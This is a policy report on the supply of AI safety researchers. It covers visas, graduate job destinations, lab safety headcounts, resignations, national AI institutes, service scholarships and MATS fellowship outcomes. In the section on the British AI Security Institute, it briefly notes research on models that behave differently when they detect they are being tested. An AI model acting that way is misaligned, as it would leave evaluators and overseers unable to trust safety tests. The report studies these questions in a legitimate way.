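Companies can move jobs as well as people. Reuters reports that changes in visa processing have led some of the largest H-1B employers, including Google's parent, Alphabet, to expand in India. If a company moves a whole team, the team's research may barely change. A safety team that works closely with the people training the newest model may be harder to move than most, though remote work has reduced this difficulty.

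Migration can help alignment research even when nobody changes topics. An alignment researcher who gains access to better models, more computing power and experienced colleagues will probably get more done. But a move's effect on output is much harder to measure than its effect on headcount, and officials applying a visa rule can't know in advance who will benefit most.

### Routes for safety researchers

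A government that wanted more safety researchers could reserve visas for them or give them extra entries in a lottery. Either would require a legal definition of AI safety that officials could apply to thousands of cases. Even specialists disagree about which finished papers count as safety research, and a visa officer would often have only a job offer and a research plan to judge by.

Even fairly accurate officers would admit many of the wrong people, because safety researchers are a small minority. Suppose 500 of 10,000 applicants work on safety. If officers recognise 80% of them and wrongly accept 5% of everyone else, they will admit 400 safety researchers and 475 other people. More than half of the visas would go to the wrong applicants, even if nobody tried to exploit the rule. Lawyers would then learn which words worked, and would describe a proposal to make a model more accurate as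 one to make it more reliable.

A narrow definition would reduce these errors but create others. A law that listed only interpretability, oversight and control would exclude a biologist who tests whether models help people make weapons, and new methods could make the list outdated within a few years. A definition broad enough to avoid these problems would include most trustworthy AI research and perhaps ordinary software testing.

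Officials would also have to decide what happens when a visa holder changes topic. If the visa depended on staying in safety research, a researcher whose results led towards a capability problem could lose the right to remain, and employers would need to report on their staff's research. These conditions would make the visa unattractive and expensive to enforce. Permanent residence avoids the problem by letting people change topic freely, but some of them will move to other work, as other trainees do.

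Governments can more easily select alignment researchers through institutions that already judge research. Under Britain's Global Talent visa, for example, a grant from an approved funder can serve as evidence of a researcher's quality. If the government made sure the approved list included bodies that fund alignment, people working on those grants could qualify without visa officers having to define alignment, because expert reviewers would already have done so when they awarded the money. The United States could similarly tell officers to treat a competitive federal grant for AI safety as strong evidence for a national interest waiver.

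This approach depends on the funder, so if a programme runs only once, as the Alignment Project may, the visa route closes with it. A project leader could also relabel existing work to win the grant and gain a visa route for the whole team. But reviewers would have to guard against relabelling anyway to protect the grant money, so the extra risk is modest.

The simplest change for the United States would be to exempt all small nonprofits from the proposed H-1B fee, whether or not research is a fundamental activity. This would help some organisations with no connection to AI, but it would avoid arguments about what counts as safety. If 100 people a year joined safety nonprofits under the exemption, the government would lose $10.3 million, or about 0.1% of the $8.8 billion it hopes to raise. The full cost would depend on how many other small nonprofits used the exemption. Exempted nonprofits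 would still face the H-1B lottery, which only Congress could remove.

A visa route for established safety researchers would mostly relocate people who already do the work. To increase the number of safety researchers worldwide, a government could instead combine a visa with paid training for people from other fields, such as a Brazilian physicist who wants to spend two years learning interpretability. This route would select for ability and interest rather than a record in safety, so officials would not need to decide whether an applicant's earlier work counted as safety research. Whether trainees stayed in the field would depend on who was hiring.

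## Who hires trained AI researchers and for what work

About two-thirds of new AI PhD graduates in the United States and Canada take their first job in industry, where the employer mostly decides what they work on. Surveys of these graduates record the sector but not the research topic, so estimates of how many of the jobs are in safety have to rely on staff counts and publications, both of which are rough measures.

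### Where new doctorates go

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics, gives the first jobs of new AI doctorates in the two countries:

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Total | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 154 | 49% |
| 2021 | 195 | 84 | 2 | 281 | 69% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 362 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 388 | 72% |
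| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 442 | 65% |

The totals leave out graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in other work. Including them lowers industry's share in 2024 to 63%.

Between 2022 and 2024 the total rose by 80, and universities hired 66 of the extra people. The AI Index treats this as a challenge to the idea of a "brain drain" from academia, but the shift may not have lasted. Its figures come from the Computing Research Association's Taulbee Survey of North American computing departments, which now has results for 2025. These results cover all computing doctorates, not just AI. Among 63 departments that reported every year, industry's share of known jobs fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025. Academia's share fell from 40.1% in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025.

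Departments often lose track of their graduates. The 2025 survey covered 2,093 people who had earned American computing doctorates. Of these, 935 had gone into industry, 488 into academia and 44 into government, but departments didn't know what 578 were doing. Industry hired 61.7% of the graduates whose outcomes were known. Its share of the whole group would be 72% if all the missing graduates had joined companies, and 45% if none had. Some departments also don't answer the survey. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) puts its average response rate at 73% for American institutions.

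The AI figures also cover a narrow group. By the AI Index's broader count, American universities awarded about 6,000 doctorates in fields related to AI software in 2024, more than ten times the 442 people in the table.

Like Britain's Graduate Outcomes survey, these figures don't show what the graduates work on. Departments already report each graduate's research specialty to the Computing Research Association. A separate category for AI safety would show which sectors hire people with safety doctorates, but not whether they keep working on safety after they are hired.

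### Safety staff at frontier labs

The best-known estimate of safety staffing, which its author calls rough, is from a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026). According to Mentat, a site that summarises AI news, Olson estimated that four leading labs had about 373 full-time safety staff, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three were at xAI.

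That percentage understates safety's share of research staff, because the 11,000 include salespeople, lawyers and all other employees. Sales and related work is the largest category of job postings at both Anthropic (31%) and OpenAI (28%), according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. If a third of the 11,000 do technical research, safety staff are about 10% of the researchers. The count also depends on who qualifies as safety staff, and it probably excludes an engineer who spends one day a week training a model to refuse dangerous requests.

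These figures allow a very rough guess at how many new AI PhD graduates go into safety. If 3.4% of the 288 who entered industry in 2024 work on safety, and 4.2% of those who entered academia do, matching safety's share of papers at the main conferences that year, the total is 10 people in industry and 6 in academia, or 3.6% of the 442. Even if all nine who joined governments worked on safety, the total would be 25. The guess could be too high, since most companies that hire AI PhD graduates are not frontier labs and have no safety team. It could be too low, because a new PhD graduate at a frontier lab is more likely than a typical employee to do research.

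### What the labs publish

Safety looks much more prominent in the labs' publications. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to identify papers on "safety & reliability", a broad category that includes bias and the behaviour of products already in use.

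| Group | Safety and reliability papers | Other total given | Safety and reliability share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies | 383 | 2,157 | 15–18% |
| Six universities | 795 | 6,104 | 12–13% |

The shares are ranges because it is unclear whether the paper's larger totals include the safety papers. Their label, "All Generative AI", suggests they do, but the paper's overall figure of 9,439 papers is the sum of all four numbers, which suggests they don't. Either way, the companies' share is slightly higher than the universities'. Judging by what each publishes, a graduate who leaves a leading university for one of these companies is not obviously moving away from safety. The companies' safety papers increasingly focus on alignment and testing before release, while only the universities still pay attention to ethics and bias.

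The main objection is that labs publish safety work more readily than capability work, because a paper on detecting deception helps a lab's reputation, while a paper on a better training method helps its competitors. Safety could therefore make up a large share of a lab's papers even if its safety team is small. If 5% of a lab's projects are on safety, and it publishes half of those but only a tenth of the rest, then for every 100 projects it would publish 2.5 on safety and 9.5 on other subjects. Safety would be about 21% of its papers.

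*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) used a language model to sort the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. It found that safety's share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling clearly at Anthropic. One reader pointed out that the count had missed many Anthropic safety posts because they are on a separate site. Another argued that what matters is safety's share of work on frontier language models, and that little of this work is public. DeepMind also publishes a lot of research on scientific applications, which lowers its safety share regardless of how much of its language model work is on safety.

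Labs can also hold back safety research. Finke mentions safety researchers at DeepMind who find it harder to get resources or permission to publish. But this account is second-hand, and most known incentives favour publishing safety work. The publication figures are therefore probably closer to an upper limit on safety's share of lab research than to an average estimate.

### Pay and equity

The AI Index links graduates' preference for industry to its "lucrative salaries", but pay for safety researchers is hard to compare fairly. The Taulbee Survey, which the National Academies describe as the principal source on computing faculty salaries, doesn't cover labs or safety nonprofits. Salary figures also exclude company shares, which universities and nonprofits can't offer.

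Equity mainly affects when people leave. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the risks of AI, had been there for four months. Staff must stay for six months before they own any of their shares, so Coxon forfeited every share. Axios notes that others who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had stayed for years and had presumably already received their stock.

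Suppose an AI lab grants a researcher $1 million in shares that they earn evenly over four years. Leaving after one year would cost them $750,000, or five years' pay at a nonprofit job with a $150,000 salary. If the company's value doubles, so does the cost of leaving. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reported that Anthropic was aiming for a stock-market listing at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI for one above $1 trillion.

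A listing could also make it easier for staff to leave. Those who can sell their shares may be able to afford years of low-paid alignment research, or to fund other people's. Which effect is larger will depend on how much of their equity staff have already earned, and there is no evidence on this yet.

High pay at labs draws safety researchers out of universities, and if a professor leaves, the pipeline also loses a supervisor. High pay doesn't by itself push people towards capability research, because labs presumably give their safety staff equity too.

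### Whether posts or people are scarce

The model at the start assumed that everyone who wanted to work on safety, and was able to, could find a job doing it. If employers offer only a few safety posts, the remaining candidates have to do something else. In the starting case, an intake of 1,000 produces 44.5 people for safety work and an intake of 2,000 produces 89. The table shows how many get safety jobs, and their share of the intake:

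| Safety posts on offer | Intake of 1,000 | Intake of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 (4.0%) | 40 (2.0%) |
| 60 | 44.5 (4.45%) | 60 (3.0%) |
| 100 | 44.5 (4.45%) | 89 (4.45%) |

If there are 60 safety posts, doubling the intake adds 44.5 candidates but only 15.5 safety researchers. The other 29 wanted to work on safety but take other jobs, which at a frontier lab will often be capability work. Doubling only the safety places would produce 79 candidates, 19 of whom would miss out. If there are 100 posts and 44.5 candidates, adding posts achieves nothing and the government should train more people.

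Graduates seem to go where the vacancies are. Computer science doctorates at the Computing Research Association's 63 departments rose by 16% in 2025. If the number of graduates with known jobs rose by the same proportion, industry hired about 30% more of them than in 2024 and universities about 4% fewer. In the previous two years, most of the additional AI PhDs had gone to universities. Graduates' preferences are unlikely to have changed that much in a year, so a change in hiring is the more likely cause, though a change in which graduates the departments tracked could also explain some of the shift.

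Some direct evidence also suggests that money for safety work is scarcer than people who want to do it. Britain's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications for 60 grants and turned down 41 shortlisted proposals. The job market for beginners in general may be getting harder too. The AI Index reports that employment among the youngest software developers has fallen since 2024, even as AI hiring has grown.

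The opposing case is that good safety researchers are scarce and that the number of posts grows when there are more of them. A strong researcher can win a grant, persuade a donor or start an organisation, and then hire others. On this view, if a government trains excellent people, someone will employ them. Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer who founded LawZero, made a version of this argument in October 2026. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he writes that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work, and that such groups lack "time, and people like you". At an assumed $400,000 per person a year for pay and computing, $200 million would employ 100 people for five years. That is a sixth of the number of people who worked in technical safety in 2025.

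Bengio is recruiting, so he has a reason to emphasise the shortage. Technical safety staff grew from about 300 in 2022 to about 620 in 2025. This fits his argument because it shows that the number of posts can grow quickly, but it fits the other argument equally well, since funders may have created the posts first and filled them afterwards.

Both sides may be right about different people. Organisations can struggle to find someone to lead a research programme, while hundreds of new graduates compete for the junior posts that such a person would create. National pipelines mostly produce new graduates. If the shortage is of experienced leaders, a government would do better to help a few senior machine-learning researchers move into alignment, as the Alignment Project tried to do, and expand doctoral places once there are people to employ the graduates.

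Job advertisements could help settle the question. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of postings at Anthropic and OpenAI. Researchers could classify the research postings as safety or capability and compare how long each kind stays open. If safety postings stayed open much longer, or the pay they offered rose, that would suggest a shortage of candidates. The measure would be imperfect because, as Epoch AI cautions, one posting can lead to ten hires or none. It would also miss nonprofits, where the balance could be different.

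### Moving between safety and capability work

Researchers change subject after they are hired, and inside a lab they can do so without resigning. *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a critical blog post by Intelligibberish, reports that OpenAI broke up its seven-person Mission Alignment team in February 2026 and moved the staff to other parts of the company. A survey of where researchers work would miss any change in what those seven work on.

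An interest in safety can lead people into capability work. Anthropic's commitment to safety appears to have helped it attract engineers from its rivals, according to Fortune (2025), which drew on a report by the investment firm SignalFire. But Anthropic also needs people to build its products, so a graduate who joins because they worry about AI may end up making the next model more capable, perhaps believing that a careful company should be at the frontier.

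Coxon spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so his departure took a researcher out of model training, not safety. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, though he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. Two safety leaders at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of his warning and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads a team on overseeing models, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

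Two other people who left AI companies that autumn had worked in safety. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes moving to METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems. David Robinson left OpenAI after writing the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He argued that OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and then fixing them guarantees periodic failures, which grow as systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

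These resignations changed the number of safety researchers very little. Benton moved from one safety employer to another, which counts as retention. Robinson's departure reduces the number by one unless he finds another safety job, and Coxon's adds one only if he takes a safety job. The resignations could have a larger effect on other people. Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views within days, and *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk afterward. Some of those readers may decide to train in safety, but any such effect would take years to appear in the figures.

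The people most likely to move into safety research may already work at the labs. Nolan counted more than 1,300 employees who signed a July 2026 letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development. If 1,000 of them worked on something other than safety and 5% of those switched, the field would gain 50 people who already understand frontier models, more than any British doctoral centre can supply in a year.

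### Staying or leaving

In an October article, Bengio asked safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. He argues that the companies' safety efforts are not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflict with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the claim that each company must win because its rivals would be worse.

Bengio concedes that staff at the labs have far more information and resources than anyone outside, which is one reason to stay. A researcher who wants to know whether an unreleased model behaves deceptively needs access to that model, which a university can rarely provide. Benton also describes colleagues who feel that if they stopped, less conscientious people would take their place. Coxon, whom Bengio quotes, saw this attitude as a kind of resignation, in which people accept the race and try to make their own part of it as safe as they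 can.

When a safety researcher leaves a lab for a nonprofit, the effect on the amount of safety research depends on what the lab does with the empty post. If the lab hires a capability researcher to fill it, the safety field gains a person. If it recruits from another safety group or leaves the post empty, the number of safety researchers stays the same, and the one who left may be less productive without access to the newest models. A capability researcher who moves to alignment adds one person to safety even if the lab fills their old job.

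Outside organisations would also need enough jobs for the leavers. A quarter of the 373 safety staff in Olson's count is about 93 people, while all the university groups on the 2025 list together have about 130 full-time equivalents. LawZero's new money could pay for many of the leavers, but few other groups have received as much. The case for leaving seems strongest for capability researchers and for people like Benton, who have a safety job to go to. It is weaker for someone whose work depends on a lab's unreleased models, unless they think the lab ignores their results.

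### Jobs that regulation could create

Regulation could increase demand for researchers by requiring companies to do safety work they would otherwise skip. Benton wants companies to report incidents and near-misses, meet minimum standards in their safety frameworks and submit to independent assessments. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reports a similar call for companies to make AI breaches public. Strauss and colleagues note that independent testing regimes exist for medicines, cars and aircraft but not for AI.

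Suppose, using invented figures, that a law applies to ten developers, each of which releases three major models a year, and that independent testing takes 12 people two months per model. Testing would require 60 full-time posts. If each developer also needs 15 people to prepare its risk assessments, the total is 210, or about a third of the technical safety headcount in 2025.

Most of these posts would be in testing and assurance, not alignment research. They would suit graduates of York's doctoral centre, who learn to judge whether the evidence shows that a system is safe. Such a rule would therefore help retain people the state has already trained. It would do less for theorists working on how to align highly capable systems, because a company can comply with a testing rule without solving that problem. Some of the posts might also come to consist mostly of paperwork, especially if the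 law specified which documents a company must produce but not how good they must be.

If skilled people are scarce, a sudden requirement could reduce alignment research, because developers and testers would have to fill 210 posts quickly and the easiest people to hire would be those already working on safety. A government could limit this by announcing the rule two or three years ahead and paying for training until then. That is long enough to retrain a software tester or a safety engineer from another industry, but too short to train a new cohort of doctoral students. Many people would also consider it far too long to wait when AI is advancing this fast.

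Who has to do the testing also matters. If the law lets developers assess themselves, the new jobs will be at the labs, under the commercial pressures that Benton and Robinson criticise. If it requires outside assessors, some of the money will go to independent organisations, which would give safety researchers more employers. Those organisations would still depend on the developers for access to models, so the law would have to guarantee that access.

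A disclosure rule would be cheaper than any of this and would fill the largest gap in the evidence. Governments could require each frontier lab to publish how many full-time staff work on safety research, how many on capability research, and how many moved between the two during the year. Labs would have some incentive to relabel jobs, as grant applicants do, so the rule would need definitions and occasional audits. Even imperfect figures would be better than a columnist's rough estimate, and governments could use them to see whether the researchers they train are finding safety jobs or only jobs at companies with safety teams.

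## Government institutes and service scholarships as a route into safety work

Governments can also employ safety researchers directly, which lets them decide what the researchers work on, whereas grants and visas only let them influence it. They can hire people who are already trained, or pay for students' degrees in return for a few years of government work.

### How a service scholarship works

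The main American service scholarship is CyberCorps, which trains cybersecurity staff. NSF runs it with DHS and the Office of Personnel Management. According to NSF's *CyberCorps Scholarship For Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026), the program began with 31 students in 2001 and had enrolled 6,146 by October 2025. Its fiscal 2025 budget was about $72 million.

NSF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Education Innovation and Scholarship for Service* sets out the current rules. Undergraduates receive a stipend of $27,000 a year and graduate students $37,000. The programme also pays tuition and gives each student $6,000 a year for expenses such as travel, books and a laptop. Support lasts up to three years, and graduates must work for the government for at least as long as they held the scholarship. A master's student with two years of funding therefore receives $86,000 on top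 of tuition and must work for the government for at least two years.

Graduates have 18 months to start a qualifying job. They have to find it themselves, as NSF's *FAQ* explains, although agencies can hire them without the usual competition. Anyone who doesn't complete the service must repay the money, and any unpaid amount becomes a federal student loan with interest from the date of the award. At least 70% of scholars are supposed to go to federal executive agencies. Most of the others can work for state or local government or for federally funded research centres, and up to 10% can teach at participating universities.

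NSF reports a placement rate of 95.3%, but this leaves out 410 graduates who were still looking for a job within their 18 months:

4,724 ÷ 4,959 = 95.3%

4,724 ÷ (4,959 + 410) = 88.0%

Some of the 410 will find posts, so in normal times the eventual rate should be between the two. The yearly figures in NSF's table don't add up to its totals, but they give a similar result, 89%, when they include people still looking.

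How long graduates stay is less certain. In a survey of 440 people who had completed their service one to eight years earlier, 52% had stayed in their first position for at least three years, the longest anyone is required to serve. A move to a different position with the same employer counted as leaving, so the share who stayed in government was probably higher. But people who stayed may have been more likely to answer. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that response rates of 32% to 50% made earlier surveys unreliable. OPM has since changed its online system to collect the information directly from graduates, but not in time for the 2025 figures.

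CyberCorps mostly produces practitioners. From 2018 to 2025, about 55% of its graduates earned master's degrees, 40% bachelor's degrees and 3.5% doctorates. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, warns that the programme could be missing an opportunity if agencies want many people with doctorates. A safety scholarship modelled on CyberCorps would supply people to test models or check agencies' AI systems, but few who could lead alignment research.

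### What happened when agencies stopped hiring

A service scholarship depends on the government having jobs to offer. Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025) reports that from February 2025, agencies including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services cancelled job offers to CyberCorps recruits. The students still had 18 months to find a post. CyberScoop's *Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them* reports that scholars face debts that often reach six figures, and that more than 200 of them are organising to seek a solution. Several told CyberScoop they regretted signing up.

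OPM said that autumn that it planned to work with NSF to give graduates more time once the government shutdown ended, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM to pursue ‘mass deferment’ of deadlines for CyberCorps students* (2025). An OPM spokesperson said that no scholars had yet moved into repayment, according to MeriTalk's *OPM, NSF Defer Job Obligations for CyberCorps Graduates Amid Shutdown*. The spokesperson presumably meant people affected by the freeze, because NSF lists 170 graduates from earlier years in repayment. NSF stopped enrolling new scholars in autumn 2025 and resumed in January 2026.

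Federal hiring has since partly recovered. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), one of the programme's main employers, cancelled its CyberCorps internships for summer 2026 (CyberMaterial, *CISA Cancels CyberCorps Summer Internships*), but by September it had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). In November, the head of OPM and the transportation secretary went to a Texas university to recruit students (Newhouse, 2026, *We're begging for people to come in*). There seems to be no public figure for how many of the 410 graduates have found posts.

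The freeze showed that students bear most of the risk in this design. Suppose a scholarship is worth $150,000. If 5% of graduates can't find a qualifying post, the average debt per student is $7,500. If 30% can't, it is $45,000, and students who could get a job at an AI company have good reason to refuse the scholarship. A government could remove much of this risk by cancelling the debt of anyone who applied for enough posts and received no offer. Some scholars suggested a similar idea when they spoke to CyberScoop.

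### The extension to AI

In 2024, NSF studied whether an AI version of CyberCorps was needed and feasible, as Congress had required. It estimated that at least 10,000 federal staff already worked with AI or had AI skills, and forecast hiring under two assumptions about growth:

| Scenario | Growth in federal AI workforce over five years | New AI hires in 2028 | Recent graduates among them, in civilian posts |
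|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 17.6% | 730–1,100 | about 400–600 |
| Accelerated | 100% | 2,300–3,400 | about 1,200–1,900 |

The study lists "expert practitioners of AI oversight and safety" among the staff that agencies would probably need, but doesn't estimate how many. If 5% of the recent graduates in the moderate scenario took such roles, they would number 20 to 30 in 2028. The forecast predates the 2025 cuts, so even the moderate scenario may now be too high.

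NSF concluded that an AI scholarship was needed and could use CyberCorps's existing rules and staff. It proposed starting with the overlap between AI and cybersecurity and expanding later to other uses of AI and to its effects on society. So far it has done only the first part. In February 2026 it renamed the programme CyberAICorps and invited universities to apply under one of two tracks, cybersecurity or AI. Students take at least four courses in their track's subject and two in the other. Those on the AI track also learn to protect AI systems from attack.

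Neither side requires a course on AI safety or alignment, and scholars can do their service in any government job with an AI or cybersecurity mission. Protecting AI systems overlaps with research on adversarial robustness, so some scholars will learn part of AI safety in the broad sense. The cybersecurity side emphasises using AI to detect intruders, which is application work.

The first 14 awards also lean towards applying AI. NSF lists project titles such as "AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Scholars Program" and "Building an AI-Powered Government Workforce". Two titles clearly concern the security of AI itself, one at the University of Central Florida and Vanderbilt University's "Secure and Trustworthy AI Research and Training Program". None mentions alignment. Titles are a rough guide to what students learn, but they show what universities thought NSF wanted.

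CyberCorps paid researchers at three universities to develop six courses on AI and cybersecurity, including one called "AI Alignment for Safe Downstream Applications". NSF could require this course, or one like it, as one of the four AI courses. That would cost little, and every scholar on the AI side would at least be introduced to alignment before starting a government job.

The effect on research would still be small. The largest scholarship award is $2.5 million. If a graduate student costs $75,000 a year, including tuition and overheads, and stays for two years, an award of that size supports about 16 people. All 14 awards would support about 230 if each were that large. If 3.5% of those students earn doctorates, as in CyberCorps, that is about eight people.

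### Staff and budgets of the national institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute is the clearest case of a state hiring people specifically for safety research. It says it has more than 100 technical staff, in addition to its policy, operations and strategy teams. The technical staff test models for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, and study whether models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Most of this is AI safety research outside alignment, though the work on test detection bears directly on whether people can trust alignment evaluations.

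The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the institute's government backing at £360 million (about $480 million) over an unstated period. Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year. They came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and many gave up far higher pay for what some call a "tour of duty".

The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. IFP, a US think tank, puts CAISI's funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million, counting a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Spread over ten years, the British money would still come to $48 million a year, more than three times CAISI's funding.

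CAISI doesn't seem to publish a headcount, but its budget sets a rough limit on its staff size. IFP assumes that a technical employee with a salary of $195,200 costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would employ at most about 43 people, with nothing left for computing. The assumed salary is almost the same as the British maximum (about $195,000), although CAISI can use special pay rules to offer senior researchers more.

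| Institute | Public funding | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| UK, AI Security Institute | £360 million, period not stated | Over 100 |
| US, CAISI | About $15 million in fiscal 2026 | No public figure; at most about 43 on this budget |
| Canada, AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | No public figure |

The Canadian institute's C$10 million a year also has to cover a research programme, so it can't employ many researchers of its own. Australia, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have similar bodies.

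CAISI is part of NIST, the US standards agency. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a plan to raise CAISI's core budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year. The House of Representatives' version of the budget would cut NIST's laboratory programmes by 14%, so any expansion of CAISI would compete with other NIST research. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $26 million for a minimal version of its duties and $84 million for all of them.

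More money for CAISI would not necessarily mean more alignment research. NIST (2026) lists its focus areas as AI adoption in the United States, support for American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries. As with AI Forge, these aims favour testing whether a model's safeguards resist attack over studying how to supervise systems more capable than people.

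### Whether the institutes train people or recruit them

Both institutes mainly seem to recruit people who already have the skills. The British institute's chief technology officer ran a governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. CAISI has also advertised for AI experts, as Smith (2026) reports in *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. As with moves from labs to nonprofits, hiring someone from a lab's safety team adds nobody to the field unless a newcomer fills the vacancy.

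Hiring people from other professions enlarges the safety field, as when an intelligence analyst learns to test models for cyberattack skills or an academic psychologist starts measuring how chatbots change people's opinions. Young recruits matter too. Xander Davies, the 25-year-old who leads the British institute's red team, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard. He might have worked on safety anyway, so even his case doesn't prove that the institute added a researcher.

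Turnover could make the institutes more important than their size suggests. Nobody seems to have published the real numbers, so the figures below for the British institute are invented. Suppose it has 100 technical posts and people stay for three years, so that it hires about 33 a year. If half of them are new to safety and 70% of those newcomers stay in the field after leaving, the institute adds about 12 safety researchers a year. York's doctoral centre plans to admit the same number of students each year, and they need four years to finish. But if only a tenth of the institute's recruits are new to safety, it adds two or three a year.

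The institutes could easily publish figures on where their technical staff come from and where they go. They would need to record each technical recruit's last employer and main research topic, then ask the same questions when the person leaves and again two years later. With about 100 staff, they would have to report totals instead of individual careers, especially for people from intelligence agencies. An outside researcher could start by looking up the earlier and later work of everyone named on the British institute's papers, though this would miss staff whose work is secret.

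Secrecy can also make a government post less useful as training. The British institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. In June 2026, a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. A young researcher who spends three years on unpublished evaluations learns a great deal but has little to show a university. Labs and evaluation companies are more likely to know what such experience is worth, so the researcher may end up working for one of them.

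A service scholarship could supply the institutes with newcomers, but they have too few vacancies to hire a large number of graduates. With 33 openings a year, the institute would have to turn away at least 17 graduates from a scheme that produced 50 a year, and hiring the other 33 would leave no room for experienced people. CyberCorps avoids this problem by letting graduates serve at hundreds of agencies, laboratories and universities. A safety scholarship would need similar breadth, for example by counting work at independent evaluation organisations or in university alignment groups as service. The government would then no longer choose the work directly, so it would have to check that each job was safety research.

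## What specialist safety fellowships achieve

Charities already run short fellowships that prepare people for safety jobs at many employers. They mostly take graduates and people with other careers, and try to get them into AI safety research within months. They also publish figures on what their alumni do next, which state programmes rarely do. These figures have serious flaws, but they are the closest available measure of retention and conversion.

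### How MATS works

The best-documented fellowship is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), a non-profit programme in Berkeley and London. Fellows work full time on a research project for about twelve weeks. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* promises each fellow at least an hour a week with a mentor, and most also see a research manager weekly. Fellows with a strong project and their mentor's backing can apply for another six or twelve months of funding, and about 80% of those who apply get it.

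Applicants choose a broad track, such as empirical or policy research, and then apply to individual mentors, much as they would to doctoral supervisors. For summer 2026, MATS used a language model to remove the weakest applications and score the rest. In the empirical track the score was

0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Mentors then reviewed the high scorers and ranked the people they wanted. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the results:

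| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors' review | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by a mentor | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

In summer 2022, MATS accepted a third of its applicants. Selection is now much tougher but still imprecise. MATS (2026) found that application data explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. Coding test scores predicted who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' ratings of those fellows.

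In late 2024, Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, said an additional fellow cost $35,000. MATS has since become more generous. For winter 2027, it offers $6,400 a month and up to $16,000 a month of computing for technical fellows, plus housing, meals and travel. A technical fellow who used all of the computing budget would cost $67,200 over three months, before housing, food and staff. UKRI's first doctoral centres cost about £100,000 per student, so a fellowship is not especially cheap, but it takes much less time than a doctorate.

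### What alumni do next

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. Only 1.4% were working on capabilities.

The 1.4% is one person. MATS first published the figure as 7%, or five people, then removed two who finished the programme too late to be in scope and two whose answers arrived after the data used in the analysis. Restoring the two late answers would give 3 of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS considers that misleading because it also left out other late answers.

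The categories are also loose. MATS reports that, of the three in-scope alumni who chose the capabilities label, one was on Anthropic's pretraining team but another was working on start-ups meant to boost AI safety. Staff on the labs' safety teams generally chose the alignment label, and a few chose both. Independent research can mean anything from a funded project to a gap between jobs, so the 49% is a better guide to how many alumni had found an employer.

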